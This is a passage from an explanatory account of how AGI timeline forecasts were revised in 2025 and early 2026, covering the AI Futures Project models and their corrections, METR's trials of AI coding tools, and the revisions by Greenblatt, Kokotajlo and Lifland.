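Lifland had begun revising the model before the critique came out. A new version went online in early June without an announcement. It replaced the fixed 10% reduction with a range, let the acceleration begin at longer horizons, and modelled the research workforce in more detail. The two methods' median dates for an SC moved to 2029 and 2030, though both methods still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027.

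In his first reply to titotal, Lifland wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later edited the reply to say that the critique plausibly would. The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for the mistakes they had found.

In its fuller reply, AI Futures Project reports that the combined changes to the time-horizon method, using Lifland's inputs, moved the median SC date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift includes the effects of Johnson's points and a few small improvements by the team. The coding error accounts for nine of those months.

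Lifland's own AGI date moved by two years, almost as much as the model's SC date, which moved by 27 months. In April he had already placed his own SC date well after either model's, partly in case the models were flawed, so he could have treated the discovery of actual flaws as confirmation and moved his AGI date by less. The size of the change suggests that he was keeping a similar allowance for flaws nobody had found yet, or that downlift accounted for a good part of it.

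Titotal concluded more broadly that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little data behind it, and should prefer plans that work under great uncertainty. The team answered that the alternative to a poor model is intuition alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to act as if AGI is either near or far even if they won't give a probability. He is right that the decision can't be avoided, but a faulty model can be worse than an honest guess if its precision leads people to trust it too much. This model's median moved by more than two years within months of publication.

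### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools made expert programmers faster at their normal work. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

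Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers compared how long these predefined tasks took, whereas some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done.

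The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
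| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for how long the developers had predicted each task would take without AI.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI, even after weeks of using it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output, and a slightly larger share idle.

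The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much from AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers found no sign that developers who had used Cursor before did better.

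The trial had only 16 developers, so its estimate of the slowdown was imprecise. Most of them had also worked on their projects for so long that they had little to learn from AI. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal, and said that better models could soon reverse the result even for these developers.

### Why slower coding points to later dates

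The trial bears most directly on the model's factor for AI speeding up research. In the corrected model, a smaller speedup at the start means a smaller speedup at every point before the SC arrives. Halfway to the SC, the factor is about 1.9 if AI makes research 10% faster at the start, but about 1.4 if it makes research 2% faster. With a smaller starting speedup, AI contributes less to its own improvement for most of the time before the SC, which delays every later milestone.

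The measured slowdown can't be used directly in this calculation. The formula only works for a starting speedup above zero, and coding is only one part of AI research, which also involves choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. Engineers at AI companies also write different code from the trial's developers and may have better tools. The trial was a reason to lower the starting speedup but did not provide a new value for it.

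It also suggested that the gap between benchmarks and useful work was larger than it looked. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the main part of the code for tasks like those in the trial, but tended to leave out documentation and important tests or break the project's style rules. An automatic grader that checks only whether the code works might pass such an answer, but an experienced developer would still have to finish it. Given this evidence, a forecaster should require a longer time horizon for full automation, or expect the gaps after benchmark saturation to take longer to close.

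The trial also made self-reports less credible. The developers thought AI had cut their time by a fifth, when it had added almost as much. Much of the evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research came from people's impressions of their own work, so reports of large speedups inside AI companies could be wrong in the same way.

Still, the trial tested tools from early 2025, and Lifland was forecasting AI in the 2030s. A tool that slows people down can start to save them time once its code is reliable enough that checking it takes less time than writing it. The trial justified a somewhat later date, but it would have been a mistake to assume that later tools would also slow people down.

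### Later measurements of developer speed

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI now reduced completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

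Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer never finished any of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who valued AI highly. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how much time they had spent on each task.

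In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) said that newer AI models, unlike those of early 2025, appeared to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. By then, a forecaster who had moved their dates later because of downlift had good reason to reverse that part of the change, but no good measurement of how far to reverse it. The corrections to the forecasting model's code did not depend on the trial and still stood.

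In a later METR survey, published in May 2026, respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure, and their speed by 3 times (METR 2026). Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The first trial had measured a slowdown in the period that includes March 2025. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt the size of the later gains too. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

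## August to October 2025: GPT-5 and progress short of the fastest forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and later that month Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both pushed back their forecast dates. Greenblatt explained his revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and Kokotajlo publicly endorsed his reasoning.

### The case for very fast progress

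At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might soon improve much faster than before, especially at programming tasks where a computer can check the solution. His main reason was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. OpenAI had used RL to make o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies still used little computing power for RL, so they could quickly multiply the amount.

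OpenAI also seemed to have focused on questions that a model answers in one turn. If so, it might not have tried hard to train agents that work on software over many steps, and training them could bring rapid gains. Larger pretraining runs might also bring progress. Recent ones had disappointed, but perhaps for accidental reasons that companies could fix.

If these hopes had come true, Greenblatt wrote in August, METR's 50% time horizon might already have reached eight hours. AIs might also have scored close to the maximum on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified without extra computing power at answer time, and 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems.

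### What happened instead

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 1.8 more doublings, or about eight months at the pace of 2025 so far.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. By that estimate, progress in 2025 was still around 50% faster than the historical rate. He added that the data would also fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

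The evidence for a return to the old pace was weak. OpenAI released o3 in April with a horizon of about an hour and a half. Going from there to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in just under four months implies a doubling time of about six months, close to the 2024 rate. But excluding failures that METR considered spurious raises GPT-5's horizon to 2 hours 41 minutes and shortens the doubling time to about four and a half months, which eliminates the apparent slowdown after o3.

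METR later added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. The new estimates in *METR Time Horizons* (2026) show horizons growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days. Greenblatt's figures from August may therefore have understated how fast AI was improving.

GPT-5 did not surprise Greenblatt much. In late July he had predicted a horizon of 2.75 hours and said that more than six hours would be a sign of unusually fast progress. After a reader suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as impressive as possible, he replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of his update did not come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year.

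Some of that evidence was already available in July. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat weaker than the case for very fast progress had implied. No company appeared to have made a much better model through more pretraining. Greenblatt had also come to think that OpenAI had trained o3 on more software engineering than he first assumed, which left less room for a sudden gain from that kind of training.

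### Reinforcement learning and larger training runs

By August, companies had greatly scaled up RL and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but neither had brought a very large jump in capabilities. Greenblatt thought OpenAI probably hadn't started GPT-5 from a substantially better pretrained model. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected less from further pretraining than from further RL. He was also unsure how long RL would keep producing gains, because companies had not been scaling it up for long.

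However, he also saw the year's results as evidence against a plateau. If AI had been levelling off soon after GPT-4, horizons should not have kept growing at or above the earlier rate.

Some people answered that companies hadn't yet done RL properly. Models practise in "environments", which are tasks that a program can score, and many of these were poor. Better ones might cause the jump that hadn't appeared. Greenblatt replied in September, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), that companies had been improving their environments all along and that the recent trend already included those gains. He thought a steady trend was the sum of many advances that each seem enormous to the people working on them.

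He also thought practical limits would keep environments from improving too suddenly. A company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on them, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each, but organising that much human work would take time. He didn't expect much from fixing botched training runs either, because even if this had the same effect as quadrupling computing power, it would add only about half a year of progress.

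This is a good reason to doubt that any particular new technique will break the trend, but it can't show that the trend will continue, and Greenblatt didn't claim that. He counted about two breakthroughs in the last 20 years that had clearly broken it: training large neural networks and, less certainly, scaling up pretraining on text. At one a decade, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 27%.

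Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives a more pessimistic account of the same period in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). He says many people had hoped that RL on mathematics and code would also make AIs better at messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event. This RL didn't generalise as well as training models to follow instructions, which had generalised surprisingly well. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this result had lengthened their own timeline.

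Wiblin also argues that the gains from reasoning models were partly a one-off. He attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement to longer thinking time, which companies must pay for every time someone uses the model. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips to increase it another hundredfold for ordinary use.

RL is also inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps helped. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining did. Ord worked from incomplete public information, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but learning from one right-or-wrong signal is still difficult. Wiblin was not confident in the overall argument, since companies had repeatedly found something new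 to scale when the old method stopped producing gains.

### Greenblatt's probabilities before and after

Greenblatt's forecasts were for the full automation of AI research and development, a milestone close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher (SAR). These are the probabilities in the Redwood Research post.

| Full automation of AI research and development | View at the start of 2025 | View in August 2025 |
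|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. Greenblatt lowered his probability of automation before 2029 by ten percentage points, moving half of that to the next four years and half to later dates. His probability of automation by 2033 therefore fell by only five points.

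He reached this forecast by breaking the path to full automation into stages. The first is an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on benchmark tasks that take a person a month. He expected the length of tasks AI could complete at that success rate to double about every 170 days, which would put this stage about four years away, in the second half of 2029. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require an average doubling time of 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance and said he had thought it much more likely at the beginning of the year.

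Greenblatt's median for the next stage, full automation of research engineering, was around two years, even allowing for AI speeding up the work, because real projects are harder than benchmark tasks. Automating all AI research might take another three to 18 months after that. Adding the central estimates gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Automating all AI research by the start of 2029 would require the first stage to arrive early and the rest to go quickly. He thought most scenarios with full automation before 2028 would need a breakthrough that broke the trend.

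In a later comment he complained that people thought his timelines had changed a lot when they had "only moderately changed". He now put his median at January 2034, two years later than at the start of 2025. The date by which he gave automation a 25% chance had also moved two years, from July 2028 to July 2030. But he had partly reconstructed the older numbers, and he gave his old median as January 2032, a year earlier than in the August post.

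He gave earlier dates for a less demanding milestone, in which AI speeds up AI research as much as if a company's employees all worked ten times faster. He put a 25% chance on this happening by January 2029 and a 50% chance by January 2032, about two years before his median for full automation.

Greenblatt cut his estimated chance of full automation before 2029 by two-fifths, which probably matters more than the change in his median. In September, Mowshowitz agreed with him in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* that precise AGI dates have little practical importance, but wrote that large changes in the chance of upheaval within a few years can matter much more.

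He still expected progress over the next year or two to be about as fast as in the previous two years. If the trend continued, within about three years AIs would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records that in 2026 he came to expect a year of faster progress than 2025.

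One reader of the forum copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* worried that everyone was relying on METR's data, which was the best available but still only one data set. Another thought that AIs with horizons of a month or less might already speed up research enormously if people organised many of them well. Greenblatt's forecast is vulnerable to both points because he had no direct measurement of how long it takes to get from month-long benchmark tasks to automated engineering, and his two-year estimate for that step makes up much of the time he expected before automated engineering.

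### Kokotajlo moves to the end of 2029

Kokotajlo had said in the spring that he would wait until summer before revising his timelines again. He thought that if the growth of time horizons was already accelerating, it would be clear by then and he would move his dates earlier. In August he instead moved his median later, from 2028 to the end of 2029.

He announced this the day after a conversation with Greenblatt. According to AI Futures Project, he wrote that he would "recommend and directionally agree with" Greenblatt's take, but that his own numbers differed somewhat. The project treats a forecast that names only a year as the middle of that year, so it counts the change as about 18 months.

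A reply to Greenblatt's July post, evidently by Kokotajlo, gives more of his reasoning. He had once thought there was at least a 10% chance of AGI in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Now he doubted that companies could reach AGI just by putting more of their existing resources into RL on software tasks. This had seemed more plausible when o3 had just made a frightening jump and there was no trend to extrapolate.

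He hadn't given up on the idea. He recalled that in mid-2022 some smart people took the lack of a popular chatbot as a sign that language models had stalled, and that companies solved the remaining problems a few months later. He thought RL on software might likewise need more time. He also gave roughly an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. This is close to Greenblatt's rate of one trend-breaking advance a decade, although they defined a breakthrough slightly differently.

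Greenblatt described his largest disagreements with Kokotajlo in a footnote. Kokotajlo thought there was about a 35% chance that, before AIs reached 80% reliability on month-long tasks, horizon growth would accelerate enough to average one doubling every 85 days, half of Greenblatt's 170. Greenblatt gave this 10% to 15%. AIs would reach that level in the second half of 2029 at 170 days per doubling, or the second half of 2027 at 85.

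Greenblatt thought the existing data fit steady growth well. He also argued that people need much the same skills for a project of several months as for one of several years, but different skills for a task of a day or a week. An AI would therefore have to handle long projects before further doublings became much easier, and he expected this to happen later for AIs than for people. Lifland had a fairly similar intuition, that strong acceleration begins at horizons of weeks to months.

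They also disagreed greatly about how long it would take to get from month-long benchmark tasks to automated engineering, with Greenblatt expecting it to take longer. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still about four years earlier than Greenblatt's median for automated AI research. The gap would probably be wider for the same milestone, because full automation of AI research should normally come before AGI. Both had revised their forecasts in the same direction based on the same evidence, but the gap between their forecasts was still larger than either revision.

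### Anthropic keeps its date

Leaders of AI companies had also given short timelines in early 2025. Wiblin recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within two or three years.

Anthropic did not change its forecast after GPT-5. In March 2025 it had told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September that this was still roughly the company's view. Greenblatt examined the prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

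Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt took this to include fully automating AI research, which Anthropic was therefore predicting about seven years earlier than his median forecast. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

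Anthropic hadn't published the intermediate steps it expected, so Greenblatt wrote a timeline for it by compressing the events of AI 2027. He assumed Anthropic expected AI to speed up engineering, which would then speed up AI research. In his timeline, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026 and about five times as productive by September. It fully automates their work in December, and powerful AI follows in March 2027.

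Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automated engineering. Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt believed this had not happened, though he called the situation complicated. He had more sympathy for the less formal argument that AIs had gone from almost useless as software agents to fairly good in 18 months, so another 18 months might bring full automation. He still thought full automation that soon would require progress well above the trend.

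Commenters on Benjamin Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030* disagreed about whether Amodei had already moved his date. One pointed out that he had also said "2-3 years" in a podcast 20 months earlier. Others questioned whether he had meant the same level of ability both times. If he had, his forecast slipped by less than 20 months, because the earlier range ended only a few months before late 2026.

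### The Metaculus forecast and Karpathy's decade

Forecasters on Metaculus, unlike Anthropic, moved their dates later. At the beginning of 2025, they expected the first general AI system in July 2031, according to Wiblin, and by late January 2026 they expected it in November 2033. This 28-month shift is similar to Greenblatt's, though the Metaculus forecasters were predicting a different event. Wiblin thought the shift fairly reflected the mood in the industry.

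He attributes part of that mood to the fact that AI demonstrations kept getting more impressive while most workplaces changed little. AI also didn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and 2025 brought little visible progress on this problem, known as continual learning.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, shared this scepticism. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October, he said there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". When Patel asked what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work." Karpathy was not revising a published short timeline, as Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were, but his view mattered because he had built AI systems himself and expected the remaining engineering to be slow.

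FutureSearch, whose forecast for a superhuman coder (SC) had been the latest in the AI 2027 exercise, opened *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (FutureSearch, 2025) with that exchange. It thought that, for AI experts, Karpathy's view was a better argument against short timelines than its own. It then checked whether companies were using AI mainly to speed up their own research, as the scenario requires. Only Anthropic seemed heavily focused on this, while OpenAI had moved strongly toward consumer products such as its Sora video app. This was weak evidence about the companies' internal research, because outsiders can see product launches much more easily.

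In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin writes that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Karpathy had changed his mind about how useful agents already were, which is a different question from how long it will take to build AGI.

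## November 2025 to January 2026: a new model and later medians

At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the April model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts timelines and takeoff together. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already moved their AGI dates later while the team was building it. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That month, Lifland moved his median from 2033 to 2035 because of the new model's intermediate results.

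| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI, July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI, November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder (AC), with the new model | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The November entries name only a year, so the small changes between November and January may just reflect more exact wording.

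The AC dates are for an easier milestone than AGI. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years since April, when it was 2028. Comparing that April date with his AC date of late 2029 would make the change look like little more than a year. The AC dates also help explain why the two men's AGI medians are four years apart. More than two and a half years of that gap comes from their disagreement about when AI will automate coding, and the rest comes from what they expect to happen afterward.

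### From time horizons to automated coding

The new model measures AI progress in "effective compute". Thomas Kwa of METR, who talked the model through with its builders, set out its main equations in *Summary of the AI Futures Model*. Effective compute, E, is the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S:

E = C × S

If a company trains with four times as much computing power and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is 12 times as high. Someone using the old methods would need 12 times the original computing power to build an equally good AI.

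METR's extrapolation plots the time horizon against calendar time, which assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Model plots it against effective compute instead. In this model, a slowdown in chip production or investment delays the AC by slowing the growth of effective compute, while the AC comes sooner if AI speeds up research.

One of the modellers explained the procedure in a reply under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. The modellers estimate how effective compute would have grown without help from AI, and use this to match time horizons to levels of effective compute. They then extend the relationship until the horizon is long enough for an AC, which gives the effective compute an AC needs. The model uses time horizons only for this step.

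They next fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. It has to reach 100% at the AC's level of effective compute and match their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. The total amount of coding labour then comes from a formula that economists often use for automation:

coding labour = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Gᵢ is the human and AI labour spent on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. A negative ρ means that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another, so the tasks AI can't do limit total output. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly and the human coders move to the other half, the formula gives 2.8 times as much coding labour as before. With 90% of tasks automated, it gives about 32 times as much.

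Many coders working side by side also get less done than one coder working many times faster. The model accounts for this by raising coding labour to the power of about 0.5, which reduces 2.8 to 1.7 and 32 to 5.6.

Better coding lets a company run more experiments, but the experiments need computing power too. The model combines the two into "experiment throughput", X:

X = (α × K^ρₓ + (1 − α) × L^ρₓ)^(1/ρₓ), with ρₓ = −0.155

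L is coding labour after the adjustment for working in parallel, K is the computing power available for experiments raised to the power of 0.65, and α sets the weight of each. Because ρₓ is negative, a company with a fixed number of chips has a maximum research speed, even with unlimited coders. The team is very unsure about this maximum, and its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace of research.

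Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, and it determines how fast software improves:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. This equation completes a feedback loop. More efficient software raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more coding, which increases research effort.

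The time horizon is still the weakest part of the coding stage. Lifland now required a horizon of about 125 years for an AC, compared with his central guess of ten years for a superhuman coder (SC) in April. One reader, evidently Kwa, thought AI could automate most coding with a horizon far shorter than even three years, after which experiments and research taste would be the bottleneck. A member of the team, evidently Kokotajlo, agreed that 125 years was "complete overkill" and said this was a big part of why he set his own requirement lower. Another reader defended the long horizon as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding of a project that short test tasks don't require.

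Nobody has timed a person on a 125-year task, so the two sides disagree about how to interpret a number beyond anything measured. The modeller who explained the procedure wanted other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs, but the team didn't have time to add any before the launch. Lifland and colleagues added two methods in 2026, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue.

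### Automating research taste

An AC makes experiments faster to carry out, but people still choose most of them. The model's next stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the company's best human.

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning the latter's experiments are 3.7 times as valuable on average. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. In the model, an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles.

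In the model, AIs replace the human researchers they outperform, and the company's research taste is the average across the AIs and the remaining humans. At first this has little effect, because replacing the weakest researchers barely raises the average. Once AIs are better than most of the staff, each improvement in the AIs raises the quality of nearly all the company's research.

The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the AIs' taste is when the AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, AIs have the taste of a median AI company researcher in about May 2030, when they make coding about ten times as fast. He thought that sounded about right.

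Kwa doubted that an average was the right way to combine people's taste, since a few top researchers can set the direction for everyone else. The team replied that it had meant to change this but had run out of time. Kwa also asked whether the scale still makes sense far above the human range. Taste nine standard deviations above the median would mean experiments about 50 times as valuable, and he had no idea whether that was possible.

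The team answered that the full model puts a limit on taste, so growth slows at very high levels. It also had a survey of 12 people, which suggested that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as it is from the median up. The survey gives the scale a little support within the human range, but it can't show what happens beyond it.

### When each doubling comes faster

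Once AI has fully automated AI research, the remaining question is whether progress speeds up by itself. The model's builders look at the case in which research taste improves but coding labour and computing power stay fixed. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, research effort is proportional to S^m. Putting this into the equation for software growth gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^m ÷ S^β = S^(m − β)

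When m is greater than β, better software makes software improve faster, because research taste rises quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The team calls this a "taste-only singularity". If m is smaller than β, the growth rate falls unless the company adds more computing power.

The team expresses the same condition as a ratio, b, between the time one doubling of research speed takes and the time the previous one took:

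b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which give b = 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the April takeoff model, b was about 0.7. The table shows the effect of this difference in a hypothetical case where the first doubling takes six months.

| b | Where the value comes from | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The lowest value the formula allows | 12 months |
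| 0.7 | The April model | 19 months |
| 1.0 | Steady doubling | 60 months |
| 1.2 | Lifland's median settings in the new model | 156 months |

Takeoff is faster in the full model than in the last row, because companies keep adding chips and AIs keep getting better at coding. The model's builders are also very uncertain about m and β. With Lifland's settings, the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in April. The model's median result is a slow takeoff, but some of the simulations still resemble AI 2027.

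The change from 0.7 to 1.2 comes mostly from m. In April, the team guessed how long people would need to get from an SC to a SAR without AI help, and inferred the strength of the whole feedback loop from that. For the new model, it looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the range of human performance on various measures. Using data is an improvement, but research taste may improve at a different speed from the abilities those measures track.

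### Why full coding automation came later

With all inputs set to their medians, the time-horizon version of the April model gives January 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC) if horizon growth accelerates, or September 2028 if it is steady. The new model gives December 2031 with Lifland's settings, about five years later than the accelerating case and three and a quarter years later than the steady one. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference because the new model's median settings also have accelerating growth.

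| Change to the model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | About 1 year later |
| Less speedup of research by AI before the SC | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | About 1 year later |

The two years in the table's second row have two causes. One is that the April model assumed no diminishing returns, which the team hadn't realised. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. With Lifland's value for β, and everything else held fixed, the benefit of doubling research effort is gone by the time software is about nine times as efficient.

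The other cause is that the speedup from AIs partway to an SC is smaller in the new model. The coding error that titotal found accounts for half of this difference. The rest comes from the method the team chose in April, which produced larger early speedups than the new model does.

The new model also counts the computing power needed for experiments. The April model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so an AI that did the work of many engineers sped up progress without being limited by computing power. In the new model, experiments share limited computing power, and each additional coder adds less.

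The team says these improvements changed its views more than the evidence of 2025 did. It attributes only 0.6 of the five years directly to AI performance, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than its April settings predicted. That figure leaves out some evidence for faster progress, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon. The later date is therefore mainly a correction of the April forecast and is little evidence of whether AI progress had slowed.

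Some of the correction also predated December. Earlier fixes to the time-horizon method had already moved its median SC date by 27 months and contributed to Lifland's July revision. Readers who treated the July revision and the December model as separate evidence for later dates would have counted some of the same fixes twice.

The announcement originally said that the new model put full coding automation about three years later, "mostly" because AI would speed up research less before that point. It now says three to five years, and "in significant part" for that reason. On 8 January the team corrected a mistake in its comparison graphs. The correction moved the new model's SC dates slightly later and made its takeoff a bit slower. The median of the full simulation is now five years later than in the April model, and the new model gives a 9% chance that an SC arrives before the old median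 date.

The original wording made the shift look smaller and its cause simpler. The team attributes only about two of the five years to less help from AI before the SC.

### A simpler model

Kwa liked the ambition of the AI Futures Model but found the model, which has 33 parameters, very complex. He objected most to how strongly the AC date depends on the parameter for accelerating horizon growth. He spent about 15 hours building an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons, which METR published as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

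Kwa's model starts from f, the share of AI research and development that AI can already do. If AI does its share almost instantly, people can concentrate on what is left, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). He guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

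Kwa made several assumptions that should push the date later: that horizon growth doesn't accelerate, that people never become completely unnecessary, and that work on one task can't make up for delays in another. He also didn't model research taste as a separate skill. But his formula pushes the date earlier by letting a company replace scarce labour with computing power more easily than the AI Futures Model does. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032.

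Kwa's result is close to Lifland's AC date, and it shows that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on a curve that reaches infinity. It is weaker evidence for the date itself. Kwa took his inputs from educated guesses, other timelines models and conversations with people in the field, so his result partly reflects what forecasters already thought. He said he didn't put much weight on the exact year.

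The date in Kwa's model depends most on how fast improvements become harder to find and how much more capable an AI must be to automate the next share of the work. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it hits a wall, meaning that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and companies find nothing new worth scaling up. The wall is a large exception, so a forecaster's overall estimate has to account for it.

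The AI Futures Project got dates in the same general range from other methods. AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. An older model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which estimates the computing power needed for AGI from the human brain, originally gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. A related model from the research organisation Epoch, GATE, gives 2034.

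A 2023 survey of academic AI researchers gave much later median dates of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year it would reach a given probability. The team took this as a sign that most experts hadn't thought much about forecasting AGI. This is a reason to distrust the survey's exact dates, but it doesn't show that the trend-based methods are right. Those methods all assume that growth in revenue, computing power or benchmark performance will continue for years.

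### What Lifland and Kokotajlo changed by hand

With Lifland's settings, the new model's median for an AC was late 2030. He set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes or miss something important. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April, and he now thought his SC date from then was more accurate than the model's. The adjustment was smaller this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

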